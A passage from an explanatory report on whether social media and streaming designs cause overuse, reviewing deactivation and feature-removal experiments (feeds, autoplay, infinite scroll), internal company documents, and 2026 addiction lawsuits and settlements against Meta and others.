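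*Are screen time limits backfiring?* reports a series of experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit for a site such as Pinterest generally spent longer on it than people without one. Only very low limits, such as 15 seconds in a five-minute task, reduced the time. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. A five-minute task is very different from three months on one's own phone, where limits did reduce use, but these experiments suggest that not every timer helps.

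### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Some experiments have people stop using a platform entirely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The researchers then randomly chose a group of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

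Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other online activities. They knew less about the news, and their policy views became less polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, they reported using the Facebook app 22% less than people who had never left, which is further evidence of habit formation.

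But these people still wanted a lot of money to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. The break lowered the price they asked by at most 14%. If they had simply been wrong about what Facebook did for them, a month without it should have lowered the price by more. Multiplying the mean price of $180 by 172 million American users gives a consumer surplus of $31 billion for four weeks. The prices suggest that people were better off with Facebook, contrary to the survey answers, and the researchers leave open which to believe.

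*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of experiments, run before the 2020 election in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers offered some of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users $150 to leave the platform for six weeks, and offered the others $25 to leave for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of outcomes tested.

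These effects are small, equivalent on average to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook had about 22% of the effect of the average psychological intervention, which is 0.27, and leaving Instagram had about 15%. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

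Phone records from some participants help explain why the effects were small. About three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps. So the experiments mostly compare using one app with using others, and provide little evidence about the effects of using a phone less.

They are also an indirect test of claim 2. Suppose someone spends 60 minutes a day on Facebook and thinks 40 would be ideal. She might gain from dropping the last 20 minutes but lose from dropping all 60, so deactivation could have little net effect on her even though she was overusing Facebook.

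### Phones without the internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, made a bigger change. According to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, they asked 467 people, with an average age of 32, to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones but allowed calls and text messages. In the group that went first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the two-week block, then rose to 265 after it ended. About a third of the reduction remained, almost the same share as in the three weeks after Allcott and colleagues' payments stopped.

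Participants' mental health, well-being and attention all improved. Castelo and colleagues report that symptoms of depression fell by more than the average in studies of antidepressants, and that attention improved by as much as it declines over ten years of ageing. Participants also spent more time exercising, being in nature and socialising in person. Unlike the people who left Instagram, they could not switch to another app on the same phone, which may partly explain why the benefits were so much larger.

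The comparison with antidepressants is too generous, though. Drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, but there is no placebo for blocking the internet on a phone. Participants knew what the study was about and may have expected to feel better. Pamela Ferdinand notes in her account of the trial that people who kept the block on for at least ten days had started with better mental health and attention than the others. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 87.5% would do so by chance if each outcome were as likely to improve as to worsen, independently of the others.

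People may benefit from using their phones less without stopping completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which researchers asked some people to stop using their smartphones for a week and others to use them an hour a day less. Both groups felt better than people who carried on as usual. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. However, the trial relied on people's own reports of how long they used their phones.

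### Combining the smaller trials

Most trials of giving up or limiting social media are small, and researchers disagree about their combined results. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* combined 35 experiments with 7,160 participants. It found improvements of 0.22 standard deviations in depression, 0.19 in anxiety and 0.36 in well-being, with large differences between studies. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), which combined ten trials with 1,491 participants, also found a reduction in depression. But Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 studies concluded that the effects were not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed those studies in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and objected that Ferguson had not considered how long each intervention lasted.

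The length of an intervention could well matter. People who give up social media for a day may spend most of that day missing it, and in the analysis of 35 experiments, longer interventions reduced depression more. Trial size probably matters too. The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 followed more than four times as many people to the end as all 35 of those experiments combined, and their effects were much smaller. Among the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the largest effect was 0.47, in a trial with 140 people, and the average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the true effect of leaving a single platform for a few weeks is probably nearer to 0.1 than to 0.36.

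### Staying because everyone else does

People can also use a platform more than they would like without any failure of self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) studied people who use a platform but would prefer that nobody did. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary, users seem to gain from social media when researchers look at each person's choice alone, but the overall effect is negative when they also count the harm that use does to people who stay off the platform.

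Suppose every student in a year group would want $50 to leave an app while the others stayed, because leaving alone means missing the jokes and invitations. Each would also pay $20 for the whole year group to leave together. The usual method records a benefit of $50 per student, even though they would all be better off if the app did not exist. So the $50 billion to $300 billion of consumer surplus may include a good deal of money that people would demand only because they don't want to be left out.

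A daily time limit does not help these students, because each of them is already making the best choice available. They need a commitment that binds the group. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade and school have signed. Legal age limits address the same problem but are compulsory.

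This kind of overuse is not evidence for claim 2 as it stands, since each student uses the app as much as they think best given what the others do. But it can make self-control problems worse. If one person's late-night posting draws in friends, the friends' habits grow too. Allcott and colleagues' model leaves this out, so it may underestimate how much temptation raises use across society.

### How far to trust the results

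One worry is that participants do what they think the researchers want. This is most serious for the surveys, since someone who has just been paid to give up Facebook may feel he ought to report some benefit. The 2020 deactivation experiments reduced the problem by having the comparison group leave for a week as well, so everyone knew the study was about leaving. This may be another reason those experiments found small effects. The worry is weaker for Phone Dashboard's records of use, because people kept using their limits for six weeks after the last survey, and they are unlikely to have done that just to please the researchers.

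Volunteers for these experiments may also be unrepresentative. Over three million people saw the ads for the Digital Addiction experiment, and fewer than one in a thousand completed it. In the 2020 deactivation experiments, fewer than 1% of the people invited took part. Facebook ads reach people who use Facebook, and probably reach heavy users more than others. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for willingness to install a tracking app for about $25. The direction of the bias is unclear, because the Digital Addiction experiment also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, and they may have been the heaviest users. The model estimates that one in three participants had more than an hour of overuse a day, but we can't assume the same share applies to Americans in general.

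A third objection is that even if the measurements are right, they count against claim 4, the forecast that most people will give up what they value for consumption. Most people who received a self-control tool used it, and it worked. Robin Hanson predicted roughly this when he argued that people with self-control problems mainly need ways to commit in advance. People also gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, unlike the rats that starved for brain stimulation.

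It is consistent with claim 2, because people who gain from a limit must have been using more than they wanted without it. Even with limits, people still used their phones more than they wanted, and the gap between their actual and ideal use shrank by only about 5 percentage points.

Only about 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, which is odd if such limits help. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may not know about these apps, may find them too easy to evade, or may not think the lost time valuable enough to bother. The last explanation fits the estimated loss of 22 cents a day, but it is harder to believe for someone who loses two hours a day.

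## Experiments that change one design feature

Researchers can test claim 3, that deliberate design features cause a material part of people's excess use, by switching off one feature for a random group of users and measuring how their use changes. Many features could be tested this way. For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), Chen, Fu and colleagues posed as European teenagers on 17 services that each had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They identified 63 designs that prolong use and recorded 583 instances of them, about 34 per service. Social media platforms had twice as many as the other services.

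Regulators can use this inventory to decide what to look for, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much any of the designs raises use. If a company removed thirty minor designs but kept autoplay and personalised ranking, people might use its product for just as long.

### Ranked and chronological feeds

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual personalised one for three months during the 2020 American election. They worked with researchers at Meta, which had agreed not to restrict or censor the findings. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the personalised feed spent 73% more time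 on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time there than the other group. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on customised feeds, gives falls of 20% for Facebook and 10% for Instagram, apparently from the same experiment.

A fifth is a large effect, but the chronological feed also showed people different posts. Facebook's contained 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. Posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the feed, increased by 69%. People may have left sooner because the feed was easier to stop scrolling, or because it was less interesting. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent does not distinguish the two.

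*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which tested switching in both directions without the platform's help. The researchers paid 4,965 Americans on X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those already on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither change affected well-being.

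Perhaps the people who had avoided the ranked feed were those it would have engaged most. The difference could also be chance, since the uncertainty ranges overlap, and participants reported their own engagement in a survey. People who had found new accounts through the algorithm also kept following them after it was turned off, so a chronological feed can still contain many posts from accounts the algorithm introduced.

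Platforms can also rank posts for something other than engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for six months. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not change.

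Ranking may matter more than this result suggests. The extension worked only on desktop computers. It also started from the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, so the alternative feeds inherited much of the original ranking.

The largest of these experiments took place at Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommendation system while the other received every improvement Netflix made in that period. The improvements raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. The increase is tiny, but at the same pace it would compound to about 13% over ten years.

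Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, attribute the increase to better matching. The new system recommended fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles that suited particular viewers. This explanation is plausible, but the viewing figures alone cannot confirm it. *WatchLens* (2026) shows how to narrow down the cause with a much smaller experiment. The trial, with 30 students over four days, kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same, and changed only the method for selecting recommendations on each video's page. Recommending similar videos made sessions longer.

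### Autoplay

Autoplay is easier to isolate than ranking because switching it off leaves the same programmes on offer. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 American Netflix users who had autoplay on, and had half of them switch it off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and passed them to the researchers. People without autoplay watched 21 minutes a day less than the comparison group, in sessions that were 17.6 minutes shorter, and took about 24 seconds longer between episodes.

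These people had previously watched about 50 minutes a day, so 21 minutes would be a cut of roughly 40%. That estimate is probably too high. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, and the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The result for session length is more convincing, because sessions became shorter in the group without autoplay and stayed about the same in the other.

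Netflix's records also cannot show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay can keep starting episodes after a viewer is asleep. Some of the 21 minutes may therefore have been playback that nobody saw, which matters less than viewing that people regret.

### Infinite scroll and notifications

Researchers have tried interrupting infinite scroll as well as removing it. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) studied 104 people for a week on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, an app on their phones started one of three interruptions, chosen at random. One was a pop-up suggesting a break, like those that TikTok and Instagram already use. The other two grew stronger over three and a half minutes, one by covering the screen with dark spots and the other by making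 the phone vibrate.

The median time to stop was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds with vibration and 56 seconds with the spots. Only 14% of people began another long session within five minutes. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up.

No group scrolled without interruption, so the experiment cannot show how much time any of the interruptions saved. It's unlikely that half of the participants were within seven seconds of stopping anyway, so the pop-up must have ended many sessions. But stopping also brought up a questionnaire that paid £0.50, and the pop-up was the clearest signal that one was available, so a reminder without a payment would probably work less well.

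Meinhardt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues that disabled several attention-capturing designs, including infinite scroll, and reduced distraction by 21%. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Chirp, an experimental version of Twitter that let people filter their feeds and restored something like an end to the feed by telling them when they had seen everything new. People felt more in control but used it for about as long as before. That is a good outcome if they were already using Twitter as much as they wanted to, but it would have looked like a failure if the experiment had measured only time.

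There is less evidence on notifications. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) includes a one-week Netflix test on about 2,000 members, some of whom received push messages such as a reminder that a show had come out. The messages strongly increased engagement, an effect Netflix already knew about. The paper reanalyses the test to show that managers could have ended it sooner, and does not examine whether members were glad to get the messages.

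The main results so far are:

| Change | People | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook | American volunteers | 3 months | About 21% less time |
| Ranked feed switched on, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Ranked feed switched off, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06, not significant |
| Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Between 22 seconds a day less and 19 seconds more, depending on the platform |
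| New Netflix recommendations | 8.56 million | 60 days | 0.21% more days with a play |
| Netflix autoplay off | 76 | 10–17 days | 21 minutes a day less |
| Interruptions after 15 minutes of scrolling | 104 | 7 days | Median of 7 to 56 seconds to stop |

The smallest trials have some of the most striking results, partly because a trial with 38 people per group can detect only large effects, while Netflix can detect a change as small as 0.2%.

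### Which sessions people regret

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions in a week. After each session, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent more or less time than they intended.

Regret correlated much more strongly with overshooting the intended time (0.48) than with session length (0.20). When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18, while the one for overshooting barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. Someone may regret five unplanned minutes on YouTube before an exam much more than an hour they had planned to spend there.

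People also regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than others of the same length, perhaps because using the phone cut into their sleep. They seemed to regret sessions more when they had just left a work app, but this result was too uncertain to rely on. They regretted using YouTube and TikTok most and LinkedIn least. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Cho and colleagues in which people often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations but rarely regretted messaging or posting.

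The link between staying longer than intended and regretting it may be weaker than it looks. Participants reported both at the same time, after the session, and someone who already feels bad about an hour on Instagram may wrongly remember planning to stay for ten minutes. A better study would ask about intentions before each session, though asking might change what people do.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, using information such as the time of day and recent phone use. When their model compared a session that a person regretted more than usual with one that they did not, it ranked the regretted session higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding heart rate, movement and other smartwatch readings raised this only to 74%. These predictions might be accurate enough to time an occasional reminder, but a lock based on them would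 often block sessions that people were happy with.

These results support Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that companies ask people how long they meant to stay. A feature that lengthens sessions is more suspect if it also widens the gap between intended and actual time. Schaffner and colleagues measured how long Netflix sessions lasted but not that gap, so it remains unclear how many of the 21 minutes were unwanted.

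### Would people choose to be without it?

At the end of their trial, Schaffner and colleagues asked participants whether they would keep autoplay off, which is close to the test for an addictive feature. About half of those who had switched it off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. So autoplay seems to be addictive for some viewers and merely engaging for others.

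The share of users who would leave autoplay off may be higher than the third found in this study. The researchers had excluded anyone who had ever disabled autoplay, and participants answered without knowing that it had lengthened their sessions. Before the trial, 62% had disagreed that they liked Netflix to play content automatically, though all had autoplay on. Some who planned to turn it back on cited convenience, such as not having to find the remote, but one liked "putting things back like they were". On the other hand, 95% had said they felt in control of their time on Netflix, and 84% had said they watched a reasonable amount.

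If autoplay adds 21 minutes to everyone's daily viewing, and only a third of people would rather be without it, the unwanted viewing averages 7 minutes a day across the group. This figure is rough because autoplay may affect the people who would leave it off more or less than the others. But it is a better estimate of the harm than 21 minutes, and it would still be a substantial amount for people who watch 50 minutes a day.

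The evidence on ranked feeds is more indirect. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, 24% of participants were using X's chronological feed, although the ranked one was the default. Some may have been protecting themselves from overuse, but others probably just wanted to see posts from people they followed. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that recommendations and autoplay undermined users' sense of control the most, while search and playlists supported it.

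In *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), 46 people used three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened with recommendations, one opened with a search box, and one let them switch between the two. People felt more satisfied and more in control with the switchable version than with the one that opened with recommendations, and it fitted their goals better. The researchers had recruited people who already wanted to change how they used YouTube, so other users might care less about having the choice.

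Those people came from a survey of 606 YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of the changes they wanted were to watch less, while about half were to watch different videos, such as more educational ones and less comedy. A company could therefore reduce regret by changing what it recommends, even if total viewing stayed the same.

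None of these experiments tested whether people would choose in advance to go without infinite scroll or notifications, and none tested batched notifications, hidden like counts or grey screens. Phones already let people collect notifications into a summary or turn the screen grey, and Instagram lets them hide like counts. Using one of these settings for months shows a preference, but people who never use it may not know it exists. A fairer test would randomly assign people to start with the feature on or off, let them try both, and then have them choose a setting for the next month. If most people kept the setting they started with, their choices would reflect the default more than their opinion of the feature.

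### Other apps, short trials and unpublished tests

Most of these experiments recorded use of only one service, so they can't show whether someone who stops after two episodes on Netflix goes to bed or opens YouTube. If people switch to other apps as readily as those who left Facebook in 2020 did, a cut of 21 minutes on Netflix may reduce total screen time by much less. A rule that applied to every service would leave people fewer alternatives, so an experiment on one app could underestimate the rule's effect.

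Short trials could underestimate or overestimate the effect of a design change. If habits build up as Allcott and colleagues estimate, the effect of removing a feature should grow for several weeks after the change. But interruptions can become less effective as people get used to them. Ahmed and colleagues mention a trial of smartwatch prompts whose effect on screen time shrank within two weeks. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that people take about three months to adjust to a platform change, which is longer than any of the trials of autoplay or scrolling lasted.

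Testing one feature at a time can also miss how features interact. Removing autoplay may do little on an app that still sends notifications and recommends the next video. Removing all three might have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that safety settings for teenagers can't be judged one by one.

The companies are in the best position to settle these questions. Netflix regularly withholds its improvements from a small fraction of members to measure the combined effect. It had also tested each of the 2025 changes separately, but Aridor and colleagues published only the combined result. Netflix could also have asked a few thousand of the 8.56 million people in the experiment how long they had meant to watch. Other companies' internal tests have mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits.

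## Company records and court cases

Besides testing designs, companies survey users about overuse, and their staff write to each other about it. Some of these records became public because former employees copied them, and others because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a good starting point because a judge chose the quotations in it. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta, accusing it of building features that it knew would harm young people and of misleading the public about the danger. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request to end the case before trial. A judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the way that most favours the other side, here the states. The quotations therefore show what a jury could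 reasonably believe. Gonzalez Rogers did not find that it was true, and she noted "numerous disputes of fact".

### What the companies' surveys found

The order quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. That is close to the share of adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who wanted to use their phones less. But the question covered all social media, and a teenager could answer yes because of one late night before an exam or a problem that had lasted for years.

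Facebook's surveys produced much lower figures when the questions were about more serious problems. In 2019 its researchers published a survey of 20,000 American users in which about 3% reported both a lack of control over their use and serious harm to their sleep, work or relationships, which was the researchers' definition of problematic use. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal research in which one user in eight described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships.

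These figures are compatible. Claim 2 is that many people consume more than they themselves think best, which can be true even if nobody loses sleep or a job. The 56% is therefore more relevant to it, even though the question was vague, while the 3% is closer to what would worry a doctor.

The Instagram presentation also described problematic use as a reason people leave. Teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people who can't stop watching eventually quit, and it gives Meta a commercial reason to reduce overuse. The incentive may be weak, though. If 2% of other teenagers deleted the app in a year, about 4% of teenagers with a problem would delete it, and the other 96% would keep seeing advertisements, perhaps for longer than they wanted.

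### What staff wrote

In messages included in the order, one Meta employee thought it was clear that some users were addicted, and worried that trying to increase sessions gave the company an incentive to make its products more addictive. Another wrote that the product exploited weaknesses in human psychology. A third called Instagram a drug and complained that its head, Adam Mosseri, "freaked out" at the mention of dopamine. This employee called the point undeniable, but the research on dopamine doesn't support that much certainty.

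The most important quotation comes from sworn testimony given before the trial. A lawyer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether the company knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, and he answered "Yes".

School districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In a brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), six of the districts set out what they say each company knew. According to Duffy's coverage of the brief for CNN, an internal TikTok report stated that minors lack the "executive mental function" to control their screen time. Snapchat executives had acknowledged that the app dominated the lives of addicted users, and YouTube staff had written that pushing for more frequent daily use did not fit well with the company's work on digital wellbeing.

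Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that lawyers showed similar material at a hearing in Los Angeles. YouTube's documents described how people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted. TikTok's documents described a "slot machine effect" and a design that reduces users' agency.

Meta and TikTok have both accused the lawyers of cherry-picking quotations. The objection is partly fair. Among tens of thousands of employees, someone will have written almost anything about the product, and a worried chat message is not a measurement. Staff may also exaggerate to get a manager's attention. But the objection is weaker against a research presentation or the chief executive's testimony, and the companies have the rest of the documents and could publish the context.

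Knowing about a problem doesn't mean a company intended it. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that wanting something to be addictive had never factored into its design process. Even if this is true, it isn't very reassuring, because pursuing goals for users and engagement can lead to overuse that nobody intended. Nearly all of Meta's revenue in 2024 came from advertising, and Gonzalez Rogers noted that the company had to maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep that revenue. In one email, its finance chief asked for updates on goals that included millions of teenage users.

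### Features the companies tested

A few internal tests have become public. In one, Facebook and Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, partly to reduce social pressure. According to documents taken by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, staff reported in 2020 that overall measures of well-being had not changed. The company nevertheless gave users the option to hide likes in 2021. The like count may do less harm than many people assume, or its effect may have been too small or too slow for the test to detect.

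In 2024, a poorly redacted lawsuit filed by Kentucky exposed some of TikTok's research, including tests of a time-limit tool that, by default, prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. According to the complaint, one project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent, and the company planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

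A fall of 1.5 minutes is about 1%, far less than the reduction from the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Those participants were adults who set their own limits, whereas TikTok chose when its prompt appeared, and teenagers could dismiss it. TikTok's result is therefore good evidence that a weak reminder changes little, but it does little to show that people are content with their use.

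Neither test settles claim 3. The first measured well-being rather than unwanted use, and the second added a timer without changing the feed. The companies may also have switched off a feature and compared intended with actual use, but no such test seems to be public.

### Verdicts and settlements

The first of the addiction lawsuits to reach a jury concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. After five weeks of evidence, a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

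Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a jury can find it without deciding that anyone set out to addict children. Punitive damages require more than negligence, so the jury thought the companies had been worse than careless. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

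Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) saw the two verdicts as the end of the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children". But the New Mexico case was mainly about child safety and whether Meta had deceived the public. A company can mislead parents about its app's dangers without making anyone use it for longer, so the verdict provides little evidence about claim 3. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict as well.

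The states' case against Meta went to trial in August. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, it had an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge could consider but did not have to follow. Meta settled before there was a verdict. On 26 August, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta would pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle the claims of 47 states. The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

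Meta's $17 billion settlement reveals little about the facts, because a company can have good reasons to settle a case it expects to win. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, and applying its penalty per person to the whole country would come to roughly $60 billion. If Meta had faced that penalty with what it thought was a 70% chance of winning, its expected loss would have been $18 billion, slightly more than the settlement. This calculation is crude, because state laws differ and Meta also agreed to change its products, but it shows why Meta could have had reason to settle even if it expected to win. A trial would have let both sides challenge the internal documents in public, and the settlement prevented most of that.

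Most of the other test cases have ended the same way. The courts have picked a few of the thousands of pending lawsuits to try first, so both sides can see how juries respond. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), the next two teenagers whose cases were chosen after K.G.M.'s either settled or dropped their claims. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all four companies.

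A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine, and they blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both of them. Meta settled with one just before the trial and the other during jury selection. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled with both on 2 November. K.G.M.'s case was then still the only one of these test cases with a jury verdict.

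In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest penalty of the year, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and how it handled hate speech. The case was not about addiction. Meta said it would appeal.

### One plaintiff's life

Meta's main reply to the Los Angeles verdict is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a good reply to the claim that Instagram alone made K.G.M. ill, but a weaker one on the question the jury had to decide, whether Instagram was a substantial factor. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. If a girl has a difficult home life and also sleeps badly because she is on her phone until three in the morning, both the home and the phone can be substantial factors in her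 poor mental health.

The harder problem is that nobody can know how K.G.M.'s childhood would have gone without Instagram and YouTube. Researchers can compare thousands of people who left a platform with thousands who stayed, but a jury has to rely on one person's history, her medical records and expert opinion. She might also have spent the same hours on another app, as many people did when Allcott and colleagues paid them to leave Facebook or Instagram.

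The companies have raised a similar objection against the school districts, arguing that a district should have to show how much its students used each platform. The districts replied that this standard was too demanding. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the federal court refused to end the case of one district, Breathitt County in Kentucky, before trial. The districts may be right about the law, but the size of the effect is harder to judge without those numbers, because a school can prove that it hired more counsellors much more easily than it can prove how many students needed one because of Snapchat.

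The small average effects in the deactivation experiments are consistent with the jury's verdict. An average gain of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone improved by 0.05, or that one person in 20 improved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. K.G.M. could be one of the few people who are strongly affected. The experiments also lasted six weeks and mostly involved adults, while she had used the platforms since childhood. But the verdict provides very little evidence about typical users, because the people who sue are presumably among those with the most serious problems.

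### Design or content

American lawyers have a special reason to blame design, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A plaintiff who blames videos about dieting will probably lose, so K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The defendants objected many times during the trial that the questions were moving from design to content.

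Critics of the distinction between design and content are right that the videos are what hold people, since hardly anyone would scroll for hours through dull ones. But it doesn't follow that the distinction is artificial, or that calling the problem "design" is a way around the law, because design can still increase the time people spend on good videos. Suppose people watch dull videos for 5 minutes without autoplay and 6 with it, and good videos for 30 minutes without it and 50 with it. Autoplay hardly matters when the videos are dull, but it causes 20 of the 50 minutes when they are good. The Netflix experiment, in which people without autoplay watched less of the same catalogue, suggests that something like this happens.

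Personalised ranking is a much harder case, because choosing which video comes next is very close to choosing what to publish. Content can also harm users who spend only as much time as they wanted. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching a planned hour of dieting videos, the fault lies in what she saw. K.G.M.'s case combined claims about compulsive use with claims about mental health, and a jury's award of damages can't show how much of the harm came from compulsive use and how much from content.

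Courts have also disagreed about which design features companies can be sued over. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 limited the states' claims about harmful design to three kinds of feature: filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's multiple accounts. This excluded infinite scroll and autoplay, which were central to K.G.M.'s case in state court. So even if the states had won at trial, we might have learned little about the features that people most often call addictive. The states could still argue that Meta had deceived the public by denying that its products were addictive. Meta replied that its denials could not be false because "social media addiction" is not an accepted diagnosis, but the judge thought ordinary listeners might understand "addiction" more broadly.

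### The European cases

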